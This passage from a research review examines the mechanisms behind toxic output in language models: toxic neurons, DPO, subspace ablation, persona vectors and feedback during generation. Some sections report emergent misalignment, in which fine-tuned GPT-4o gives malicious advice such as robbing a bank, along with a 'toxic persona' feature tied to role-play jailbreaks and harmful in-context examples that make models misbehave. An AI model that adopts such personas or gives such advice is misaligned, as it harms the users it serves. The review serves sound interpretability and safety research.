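| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the four types make up more than half of all MLP neurons and the researchers selected them for a drop in their push towards toxicity after DPO. The patch leaves out the remaining neurons, whose push rose, which is probably why it sometimes lowers toxicity further than DPO does. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't identify a compact mechanism.

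A second experiment is more independent because it doesn't use the trained model. The researchers changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction lowers the push towards toxicity. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it did after DPO. The output matched real Wikipedia text somewhat less well, with the overlap score falling from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama-3.1-8B. Very small changes to a large part of the network can therefore match DPO's reduction in toxicity, while removing the most toxic neurons can't.

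### Why amplifying these neurons works better than suppressing them

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, found the same asymmetry in GPT-2 medium. When they multiplied the activations of toxic neurons by ten, toxicity rose quickly as they amplified more neurons. When they suppressed the neurons, the toxicity score fell by less than 0.08 from 0.48, and it sometimes rose again as they suppressed more. The drop is about the same size as the one from patching 256 neurons in the same model.

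Lee and colleagues also used amplification to undo DPO. Amplification shows that a neuron can produce toxic text when it is unusually active. Suppression tests whether the model normally depends on the neuron, and it depends little on the most toxic ones. When those are suppressed, many other neurons still push weakly in the same direction, enough to make toxic words likely.

A multilingual study seems to contradict this. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models with the English pairs from Lee and colleagues and tested them on toxic prompts in 17 languages. In mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.50 to 0.16, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. BLOOM, Llama and Aya models of up to 8 billion parameters also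 improved across languages, though less than mGPT.

To explain this, Li and colleagues looked for mGPT's toxic neurons with a probe trained on English comments. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the probe, 36 belonged to neurons that were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these vectors promote words for the same concept in several languages, such as "propaganda" in English and Russian. The same neurons were active after toxic prompts in many of the other languages, and English-only DPO reduced their activity in all of those languages.

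Subtracting a fixed amount from the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, lowered average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032, a far larger effect than suppression had in GPT-2 medium. But the subtraction can take an activation well below zero, and the neuron then adds its value vector in reverse at every token. This is closer to subtracting a toxicity direction from the residual stream than to switching the neuron off. It could make toxic words unlikely even if the 36 neurons had contributed little to them. The two results are compatible if changing toxic neurons is an effective way to reduce toxicity even though they are not its main source.

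It is unclear how much of the transfer between languages these neurons explain. Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to suppression of these neurons, but in the four models that *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* examined, suppressing toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of the reduction in toxicity. A more general cause may be that mGPT represents similar sentences in different languages in similar ways. Toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model matched more reliably with their English equivalents (correlation 0.73).

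A single neuron can be active after hostile text in both Korean and Spanish, so its key vector is unlikely to depend on a particular insult. However, all the prompts in this analysis were toxic, and the neurons might be just as active after neutral prompts in these languages. The result therefore shows that the neurons aren't tied to one language, but leaves open whether hostility activates them.

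### A small subspace shared across layers

If toxicity depends on a direction that many neurons push along, removing the direction should work better than removing neurons. Duan and colleagues tested this with a subspace, a small set of directions, because one direction may not cover insults, obscenities and sexual language alike. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* reports the same difficulty, since a single value vector could point towards one kind of toxicity and away from another.

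Their method, GloSS, begins with pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer it takes the difference between the MLP outputs for the two sentences and extracts the main directions of these differences. It then keeps the directions whose most promoted words include many entries from a list of bad words, and reduces them to a few perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ. Finally, it removes these from the value vectors:

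v new = v − Σ (v·dⱼ)dⱼ

This is the formula for ablating a direction, applied to the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Afterwards, no neuron in an edited layer can write along the removed directions, however active it is.

Removing four of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 directions lowered its toxicity score from 0.480 to 0.208 and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 32.3. The score fell from 0.425 to 0.271 in Mistral-7B with 45 of 4,096 directions removed, and from 0.465 to 0.352 in OPT-6.7B. Removing random subspaces of the same size had little effect, so the reduction didn't come from general damage to the model. Editing early layers can cause such damage, however. Mistral's perplexity rose to 232 when the edits began at layer 2, but only to 9.7 when they began at layer 3.

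These results are good evidence that much of the toxic output passes through a few directions. The evidence that all layers share the same directions is weaker. The five highest-ranked directions, from layers 14 to 21, were nearly identical, but Duan and colleagues ranked directions by their overlap with a single list of words, which favours similar ones. They also added a large multiple of a direction from layer 14 to the average hidden states at layers 1 and 24, and toxic words ranked highest at both layers. That would happen at any layer, because the readout always multiplies the hidden state by the same vocabulary vectors, and a large enough addition will dominate the result.

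The word list also limits what GloSS can remove. GloSS selects directions that promote swearwords, slurs and sexual terms, so it should affect obscenities most, insults like "selfish clown" less, and threats made of ordinary words least. GloSS edits only the MLP layers, so attention heads can still write along the removed directions, and some of the remaining toxicity may come from them.

### MLP layers compared with attention heads

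Two studies from 2026 compare the two kinds of component directly. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) edited five small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. They selected the layers that responded most differently to toxic and neutral prompts, then changed each layer's output weights so that it would subtract that difference when its input resembled the average toxic input.

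Editing MLP layers reduced the share of outputs that PolyGuard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe. The share fell by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention layers increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively, but a second classifier, LlamaGuard, showed an improvement after these edits. Beniwal and Singh suggest that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers, which attention edits may have made more common. If so, the increase does not reflect more toxic words, and the advantage of MLP edits is less clear than the PolyGuard figures suggest.

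The selected layers also differed between models. In TinyLlama they were all among the first seven, for both MLP and attention, while in Llama-3.2-3B they were layers 19 to 23. In Qwen2.5, the activations of the early MLP layers differed most. But these scores measure how strongly a layer responds to toxic text, so an early layer with a high score may detect toxicity without producing any, like the features that only detect a property.

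Overly strong edits can look like perfect detoxification. When Beniwal and Singh edited ten MLP layers of Llama-3.2-3B at their highest strength, the share of outputs that PolyGuard classified as unsafe fell from almost 40 per cent to zero. But the model had stopped writing coherent text, and its perplexity rose from 22 to over 9,000.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* studies larger models by counting the toxic words that each attention head favours. It does this with lenses, small trained converters that turn a component's output into word probabilities. In Llama-3-8B, the top five heads account for about 35 per cent of the toxic words counted, and the same head in layer 23 had the highest count each time the researchers retrained the lenses. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the top five account for only about 10 per cent.

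Setting the outputs of the 15 highest-ranked heads to zero lowered toxicity in the 8B model by 16.7 per cent, while ablating 15 random heads raised it by 4.2 per cent. This result looks fragile, because ablating the 15 heads selected by each of two other trained lenses changed toxicity by less than 1 per cent, even though both lenses also ranked the head in layer 23 first. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is hard to know whether the first lens selected better heads or the drop was due to chance.

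In the 70B model, the reductions were 4.1 per cent for the selected heads and 0.5 per cent for random ones. The researchers conclude that ablating the selected heads is no more effective than ablating random ones, because the toxic signal is spread too thinly. They may be right, but the test used only 40 prompts, too few to distinguish a small effect from none. The result does make it unlikely that 15 heads cause most of the toxicity in the larger model.

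The researchers also subtracted a toxicity direction at six kinds of places in the network. In the 8B model, subtraction worked best at the output of MLP layers, where it reduced toxicity by 34 per cent, about three times as much as at attention heads, even though the lenses had detected less toxicity there than anywhere else. The inputs to MLP layers looked very toxic through the lenses, but subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic. In GPT-2, the best place was the input to the attention layers, where subtraction had little effect in the 8B model. Subtracting a direction may also cancel what other components have written along it, so these results are better evidence of where to intervene than of where toxicity comes from.

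The evidence favours MLP layers as the larger source of toxic words, but it doesn't rule out a direct contribution from attention heads. The heads that Basile and colleagues reversed, or those that *CausalDetox* selects, might add a toxic word's direction to the residual stream directly, or they might supply the information that activates toxic neurons in later MLP layers.

### What activates the toxic neurons

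Value vectors explain how a model can write an insult that isn't in the prompt, but not how information about the prompt's hostility reached the neurons. If the toxic neurons are active at "such a" because of the earlier word "idiot", attention heads carried that information forward.

The neurons may not respond to hostility at all. Two of the prompts that Lee and colleagues print, "You are such a piece of" and "Holy", contain no toxic words. GPT-2 continues both with "shit", and subtracting neuron 770's value vector changes the continuations to "work" and "Cow". The neuron could be active simply because each prompt begins a set phrase that often ends in a swearword, much like the "full of" prompts that led all five of the early models to toxic text.

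Lee and colleagues used only Wikipedia sentences as prompts for DPO, yet the trained model also produced milder text after hostile prompts. This is weak evidence that training changed how readily the model produces toxic words in any context, rather than how it processes hostile prompts. But the rejected continuations were themselves hostile, and the model learned to lower the probability of each word in them given the words before it, so it may also have learned something about hostile contexts.

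The structure of the model allows a more direct test. Like a logit, a neuron's product with the hidden state splits into a sum, apart from rescaling:

h·k = e·k + Σ a(ℓ)·k + Σ m(ℓ)·k

Here e is the starting vector of the current token, and the sums run over the attention and MLP outputs added so far. A researcher can split each attention term by head and by the position the head attended to, which shows how much "idiot", the comma or "such" contributed to the neuron's activation at "a". Because toxicity is spread over many neurons, the calculation should cover thousands of them, each weighted by how far its value vector points towards toxicity.

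Comparing the hostile prompt with the calm one would then separate the possible causes. If heads attending to "idiot" or the comma account for most of the difference, they connect the insult in the prompt to the new insult in the continuation. If the neurons are equally active after both prompts, the phrase "such a" is enough to activate them, and any effect of the prompt's hostility on the next word must come from other components.

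## Inferring what kind of speaker or text is being continued

The information that activates toxic neurons might describe the prompt's writer rather than its words. People who call strangers idiots are more likely than others to insult their neighbours, so training probably rewards a model for inferring who is writing, and where, as well as for following the prompt's tone. On this account, the model treats a hostile prompt as evidence of a hostile writer and continues as that writer would. It produces "selfish clown" because someone who wrote "only an idiot" might well say that too.

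The claim that a language model infers who is writing means that its predictions change as they would if it had estimated who the writer was, and that something in its hidden states corresponds to that estimate. The model doesn't have to do anything like deliberate guessing.

### What one insult implies about the writer

Suppose that 5 per cent of writers are hostile and put an insult in 40 per cent of their sentences, while everyone else does so in 2 per cent. Hostile writers then use insults 20 times as often. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the writer is hostile by this ratio when an insult appears:

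odds after one insult = (0.05 / 0.95) × 20 ≈ 1.05

Odds of 1.05 to 1 are a probability of about 51 per cent. The prediction for the next sentence is an average over the two kinds of writer:

p(insult next) = Σ p(insult | writer) · p(writer | prompt)

The first insult raises the probability that the next sentence is an insult from 3.9 per cent to about 21 per cent. A second insult raises that probability to 38 per cent, and the probability that the writer is hostile to 95 per cent. Further insults can't raise the probability of another insult much more, because even a writer who is certainly hostile insults people in only 40 per cent of sentences.

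If a model made this calculation with the right frequencies, it would copy toxicity without amplifying it, so over many prompts its continuations would be as toxic as what people wrote after the same prompts. It would be more toxic than people only if its frequencies were wrong. For example, if it behaved as though 10 per cent of writers were hostile, one insult would raise the probability of the next to 28 per cent instead of 21.

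### Where the idea comes from

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained only to predict words can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that the inferred properties then influence what it writes. His simplest demonstration used an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a set B, and the third believed both, including the statements that contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements by one author.

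Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote them. Halfway through a new article, a linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's hidden state with 98 per cent accuracy. When he started the network from the average hidden state of articles by the first type, it wrote statements from set A 89 per cent of the time. The hidden state therefore affected the output as well as encoding the author's type. But in this encyclopedia the author's type was the only thing connecting one statement to the next, so the network had little else to learn. In real text, tone, topic and vocabulary also persist, and they are hard to separate from the author.

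Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) modeled this inference mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its parts follow one another, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A prompt might list names with nationalities and end with a new name. The researchers proved that an ideal predictor converges on the concept the examples share as more are added, provided that this concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. This holds even though training documents rarely look like such a list.

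A hostile writer could be one of these hidden concepts, although Xie and colleagues did not study toxic text. Their proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly. It therefore describes the behavior that training rewards but does not show what the components of a real model compute.

### Evidence accumulating in a prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a real model's behaviour follows Bayes' rule. In logarithms, the rule turns multiplication into addition. For the parking prompt, the starting log odds are −2.94, one insult adds 3.00, and the sum of about 0.05 corresponds to 51 per cent. Bigelow and colleagues used a similar sum for the log odds that a model acts as a given persona:

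log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the starting value, N is the number of examples of the persona's behaviour in the prompt, and γ and α set how fast the examples' effect accumulates. The last term describes steering, in which researchers add a vector of strength m to the hidden states. In this formula, examples act as evidence for the persona, and steering changes its initial probability.

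Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. After a prompt with up to 128 earlier answers in character, the model had to say whether it would make a certain statement. As examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. A formula fitted to the model's probabilities at some steering strengths gave predictions that correlated at 0.98 with its probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting. Contextual entrainment can't explain the rise by making "Yes" more likely, since "No" was the answer in character for half of the statements.

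The high correlation is weaker evidence for speaker inference than it looks. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula with four adjustable numbers to averages. Softmax also turns a steady rise in a logit into an S-shaped probability curve, so any mechanism that steadily raised the logit of the in-character answer would produce such a curve. The experiment shows that examples and steering combine roughly as the Bayesian account predicts, but it doesn't show that the model represents a speaker.

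### Persona vectors

Researchers have looked for such a representation with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a difference of means, like the toxicity direction described earlier, but it is computed from text the model writes itself. The researchers prompt the model to show a trait such as "evil" and then its opposite. A second model scores the responses, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and clearly show the requested behavior. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each response, then subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait. Steering with this vector should strengthen the trait.

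Copying of toxicity is clearest in base models, but they don't reliably follow an instruction to be evil. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) therefore described a character, Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm" and had OLMo-3-7B, an open model, continue stories about him, such as what he did with a neighbour's lost wallet. They did this at 17 points in the model's training.

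A usable "evil" vector appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text. The direction kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one. Vectors from early in pretraining still made the finished instruction-tuned model more evil. The main results also held for Apertus-8B, a second open model. Learning to predict human text is therefore enough to produce such directions, and later training weakens their effect without replacing them.

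A model that continues a story about Alex is describing an evil person, not writing as one, so the vector could represent stories about harmful acts. But it also changed how the tuned model answered questions in its own voice, which suggests that it captures something more general.

The method also fails on some tuned models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil responses. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model. A tuned model can therefore be sensitive to a direction even when it won't produce the text needed to find it.

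These vectors all come from the model's responses, but for speaker inference the important measurement is at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool for chatbot designers that takes this measurement in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tool projects the hidden state at the last token of the designer's instructions onto vectors for 16 traits, including toxicity, and shows the results as a forecast of the chatbot's personality. In a user study, people's expectations differed from the projections on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. The study treated the projections as the correct answers, so it can't show how well they predict what the chatbot writes.

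Accurate predictions from the projection would prove little if the instructions were plainly cruel or plainly kind, because many directions can separate such different prompts. A harder test would use ordinary hostile sentences with similar toxicity scores and measure whether the projection predicts which ones lead to toxic continuations.

### The toxic-persona feature

Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws made it malicious in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice from a single field. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi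 scheme.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after this training. They then steered GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the training text. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a character to play. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain. Suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

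Many of the ten features were active over long stretches of text, often at tokens with no obvious connection to the feature's meaning. A feature that marks a kind of character should behave this way, whereas a swearword detector would be active mainly at swearwords.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those who would give it, so their other bad habits appear too. A hostile prompt could select a character in the same way without changing the model's weights. Their experiments don't test this for ordinary hostile text, because they made the feature more active through fine-tuning or deliberate steering. They also measured malicious intent and unethical advice, not abusive language.

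### Harmful examples in the prompt

Emergent misalignment can also arise from the prompt alone. Nikita Afonin and others (2026) reported that examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area can make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They explained this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the prompt presents the examples.

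One experiment presented reckless advice about money or extreme sports in two ways. In one, eight questions with harmful answers preceded a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the same eight answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult. For each subject, the experiment used ten different sets of examples and 64 test questions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the model's answers were coherent and misaligned.

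When the financial advice was presented as examples to follow, 30.6 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 per cent when the same advice appeared in documents. For the sports advice, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know how the advice had been presented found a similar gap.

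Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation of one set of financial advice, with 128 answers for each version:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers to follow | 37.5 |
| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9 |
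| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0 |

Word copying is a poor explanation for these results, because the harmful words are the same in every row. The question-and-answer format is not enough either, since it had almost no effect once labels marked the examples as bad or as somebody else's. If the model were carrying forward a general signal of harmfulness regardless of who was speaking, the second row should also have shown some effect. Harmful content was still necessary, because a request to continue the style of safe advice produced no misaligned answers. A description of a reckless adviser, without any examples, produced misaligned answers 68.8 per cent of the time.

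Speaker inference fits most of these results, but it doesn't easily explain why a log of the assistant's own harmful answers had little effect without a request to continue. Such a log should be strong evidence about how the same assistant will answer next. The result was the same when the harmful answers appeared as real earlier turns in the conversation, with at most 4.8 per cent of answers misaligned. Instruction tuning may have made the usual assistant so probable that eight harmful answers can't outweigh it. But the model may also simply be following requests to continue a style, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following would explain their results.

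The effect is far from universal. With financial advice, 10.9 per cent of Grok 4.1's answers were misaligned after examples and none were after documents. In smaller tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect. The source of the harmful text also mattered more for some models than for others. When the advice was presented as a software tool's output, with a request to continue its style, about 45 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 2 per cent of Grok's.

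Evidence from inside a model is weaker. Liu and colleagues found a direction in gpt-oss-20b that distinguished harmful text the model was to continue from the other conditions. Steering along this direction changed the answers no more reliably than steering along control directions.

All of this concerns tuned models and reckless advice, which can be polite. A base model given half a hostile sentence, however, needs no request to continue, because finishing the sentence already means writing as its author. If the speaker-inference explanation is correct, the same insult should influence the continuation less when the prompt places it inside a closed quotation and then returns to a calm narrator.

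### From one kind of toxicity to another

If the model infers that the writer is hostile, a prompt that is toxic in one way should also make other kinds of toxicity more likely. Suppose hostile writers put a threat in 4 per cent of their sentences and everyone else in 0.1 per cent. In the earlier example, one insult would raise the probability of a threat in the next sentence from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent, even though the prompt contains no threat to copy.

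In-context emergent misalignment tests this prediction indirectly, since bad financial advice in the prompt led to bad answers on unrelated subjects. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also supports it indirectly, arguing that models use the same mechanism for different types of harm. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing selected weights made a fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions less harmful. Neither result shows whether one kind of abusive language in a prompt leads to another kind in the output.

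Waldis and colleagues scored six kinds of toxicity, so their data would allow a more direct test. One could check whether prompts that score high for threats but low for profanity and insults lead to more profanity and insults in the continuations than calm prompts on the same subject do. Correlating the scores would not be enough, because Perspective often gives the same sentence high scores for several kinds of toxicity.

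Zhang and colleagues read toxic continuations and found that the kind of toxicity often carried over from the prompt. This seems to count against speaker inference, but the model could be distinguishing people who swear from people who threaten, and continuing each in their own way. However, if researchers can add new types of speaker after seeing the results, speaker inference will fit any pattern. They would have to specify the types beforehand, perhaps by measuring which kinds of toxicity occur together in real people's writing.

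### Speaker or tone

If a prompt containing one kind of toxicity made a model produce other kinds, that would not show that the model had inferred a toxic speaker, because a general signal of hostility in the text would have the same effect. Persona vectors are ambiguous in the same way. Evil responses are usually harsher than harmless ones, so a vector that separates them may only represent tone. Andreas described a neuron that tracks whether a product review is favourable as representing the reviewer's intention, but it could equally represent the sentiment of the text.

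Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrate "evil" with advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and return it empty, which is dishonest but contains no abusive language. Amplifying the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o also produced more recommendations of illegal acts. These vectors and features therefore seem to capture how someone behaves as well as how they sound. That still falls short of representing a speaker, because a disposition to give harmful answers could apply to the whole text, regardless of who is talking.

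A prompt with two speakers could separate these possibilities. Suppose Ann, who insults everyone, is arguing with Ben, who stays polite, and two versions of the prompt differ only in whether they end with "Ann" or "Ben" as the next speaker. If the model tracks speakers, new insults should be common after "Ann" and rare after "Ben", and the persona vector's reading should be higher at "Ann". Repeated insults wouldn't count, because an induction head could use Ann's name to locate her earlier lines and copy them. Some hostility would probably appear after "Ben" anyway, since *Guilt by Association* found that concepts leak from one person to another. But if the reading were as high at "Ben" as at "Ann", the vector would be measuring the tone of the argument.

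## How toxicity grows while the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time and predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. If the continuation of the parking prompt begins "is that idiot, every single night", the next sentence follows two insults instead of one. Induction heads have a second "idiot" to copy, and if the model infers what kind of person is writing, it has more evidence that the writer is hostile. The hidden states over the prompt don't change, because attention heads can't read from later tokens, but positions after the model's own insult can draw on it as well as on the prompt.

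The same feedback can also make a text milder, because the model attends to the calm sentences it has written too. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so any weight on a calm sentence leaves less for insults.

### A toy model

A toy model with invented numbers shows when toxicity would grow. Suppose every sentence is either toxic or not. Let s be the toxic share of the text so far, including the prompt, and p(s) the chance that the next sentence is toxic. After n sentences, the next one changes s on average by

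(p(s) − s) / (n + 1)

So the toxic share tends to grow only where p(s) is greater than s. The table compares two possible curves, the straight line p = 0.05 + 0.6s and the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + exp(−8(s − 0.4))).

| Toxic share so far, s | Straight line, p(s) | S-shaped curve, p(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

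A model that follows the straight line copies toxicity, since each toxic sentence makes another more likely. But p(s) exceeds s only when s is below 0.125, so a higher starting share of toxic sentences drifts down toward 0.125. The drift is slow because each new sentence is a smaller part of the text. If two of a prompt's four sentences are toxic, the share still averages about 0.28 after 36 more sentences. Such a model could be more toxic than people if people's line is lower, but it wouldn't make a hostile text more hostile.

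With the S-shaped curve, the share of toxic sentences tends to fall to about 0.06 if it starts below about 0.285, and to rise to about 0.99 if it starts above that. Near this threshold, a single sentence can determine whether the share rises or falls. For example, if one of a prompt's three sentences is toxic, the next has a 37 per cent chance of being toxic. If it is toxic, the share rises to 0.5 and the chance that the following sentence is toxic rises to 69 per cent. If it is calm, they fall to 0.25 and 23 per cent.

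Exact copying, p(s) = s, lies between these cases. The toxic share stays the same on average but differs between continuations. If a text starts with one toxic and one calm sentence, its toxic share after a very long continuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Among 25 such texts, the highest share would be 0.96 on average, even though the model has no tendency to amplify toxicity.

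Toxicity can also grow within a text without the model being more toxic than people. Take the earlier example, in which hostile writers put an insult in 40 per cent of their sentences and everyone else in 2 per cent. If four of the first 20 sentences contain an insult, a model that correctly estimates which kind of writer it is continuing would give the next sentence a 31 per cent chance of containing one, well above the 20 per cent so far. The share would tend to rise towards 40 per cent, as it would in the hostile writer's own text.

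### Choosing words from the probabilities

The rule for picking tokens, called the decoding strategy, can change p(s) without any change to the model. One common setting, the temperature T, divides every logit before softmax. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. For example, if an insult has a probability of 50 per cent after a hostile prompt and two other words have 30 and 20 per cent, lowering T to 0.5 raises the insult to 66 per cent. If the insult has 5 per cent after a calm prompt and the other words have 60 and 35 per cent, the same change lowers it to 0.5 per cent.

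Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the software always picks the most likely token. If it did the same with whole sentences in the toy model, the straight line would become a step. Every sentence would be toxic when s was above 0.75, and no sentence would be toxic when s was below it.

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how the settings for choosing words affect toxicity in GPT-2 Large and CTRL, both from 2019. They used 5,000 story prompts and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of up to 200 tokens. After story prompts, allowing more of the less likely words tended to raise toxicity, and lowering the temperature reduced it. After toxic prompts, the trends reversed. They concluded that toxic words are unlikely candidates after an ordinary prompt and likely ones after a toxic prompt.

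Within the usual range of settings, the effect was small. When GPT-2 chose among the 40 most likely tokens instead of the top 10, average toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.47 after toxic prompts and from 0.22 to 0.21 after story prompts. The drop after story prompts goes slightly against the general trend.

Beam search had a larger effect. It extends several candidate continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. After toxic prompts, it raised toxicity significantly, and more so with more candidates. Xu and colleagues suggest that it favours likely words and strengthens this bias at each step. But they scored each continuation as a whole, so they didn't show that toxicity increases as the text goes on.

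They also saw a possible sign of amplification, because GPT-2's stories were more toxic than a sample of its training text, which averaged 0.133. But the sample was of web pages in general, not stories, and one of the story prompts is about a god who hunts other gods, so the subject matter may explain some of the difference.

### Repetition loops

Feedback is easiest to measure when a model repeats itself exactly. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 750 million parameters that often got stuck repeating one sentence under greedy decoding. To see why, they placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context and measured the probability of its tokens in the next copy. A single earlier copy made more than 90 per cent of the tokens more likely. The average probability rose with further copies before levelling off, and it rose faster for sentences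 with a higher initial probability.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

These results also show a gap in the toy model. The language model is more likely to repeat a sentence after ten copies than after one, even when the context contains nothing else in either case. If toxicity behaves similarly, p depends on the number of toxic sentences as well as their share.

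Random sampling makes repetition loops less likely, since the software sometimes picks a token that breaks the pattern.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for the internal causes of repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They located the layers that most favoured another "Jack" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack". In those layers, they amplified sparse-autoencoder features one at a time and kept the ones that made the output repetitive. Their repetition score rises as more of a text's words occur more than once, so even ordinary text scores above zero.

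On questions that asked for lists, amplifying all the repetition features in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B raised the repetition score from 0.28 to 0.62. Amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.29. But the researchers had selected the repetition features for this effect, so the increase was expected. Deactivating them is the better test, and it lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. On ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove, deactivating them lowered the score only from 0.19 to 0.17.

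None of this involved toxic text, so it is unknown whether the same features would sustain a loop of insults.

### Feeding a model's text back to it

Researchers can also study feedback by giving a model its own output as the next input. In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models for up to 15 rounds, asking for a more toxic version each time. Between the first and last rounds, average toxicity rose from 0.27 to 0.62 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.53 to 0.66 in GPT-4 Turbo. In most models, toxicity rose fastest in the early rounds and then levelled off.

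The researchers requested every increase, so this isn't spontaneous drift. They also passed on the most toxic of five outputs each round, which could raise the scores even if the model's rewrites were on average exactly as toxic as their inputs. If the rewrites' scores varied randomly around the input's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of five would average about 0.06 above the input, and a text that started at 0.30 would reach about 0.59 after five rounds.

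By contrast, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that toxicity quickly fell to near zero in every condition when nobody asked for it or selected for it. Using six models, they passed 20 human texts, chosen to cover a range of properties including toxicity, along chains of 50 steps. At each step a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and only its output was passed on.

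They fitted a straight line to the toxicity at the start and end of each chain:

final = I + b · initial

If b is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the fixed value I/(1 − b). For the toy model's straight line, this value is 0.05/(1 − 0.6) = 0.125. The pull towards the fixed value was stronger for toxicity than for the texts' length, positivity or difficulty, and stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it.

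Most of these models were instruction-tuned, but the base versions of two of them ended at similar levels of toxicity. This is evidence against runaway growth as the normal outcome, even in base models. However, a straight line can't reveal a threshold, and each step discarded the earlier text, so insults couldn't accumulate as they do in one long continuation.

### Hostility over the turns of a conversation

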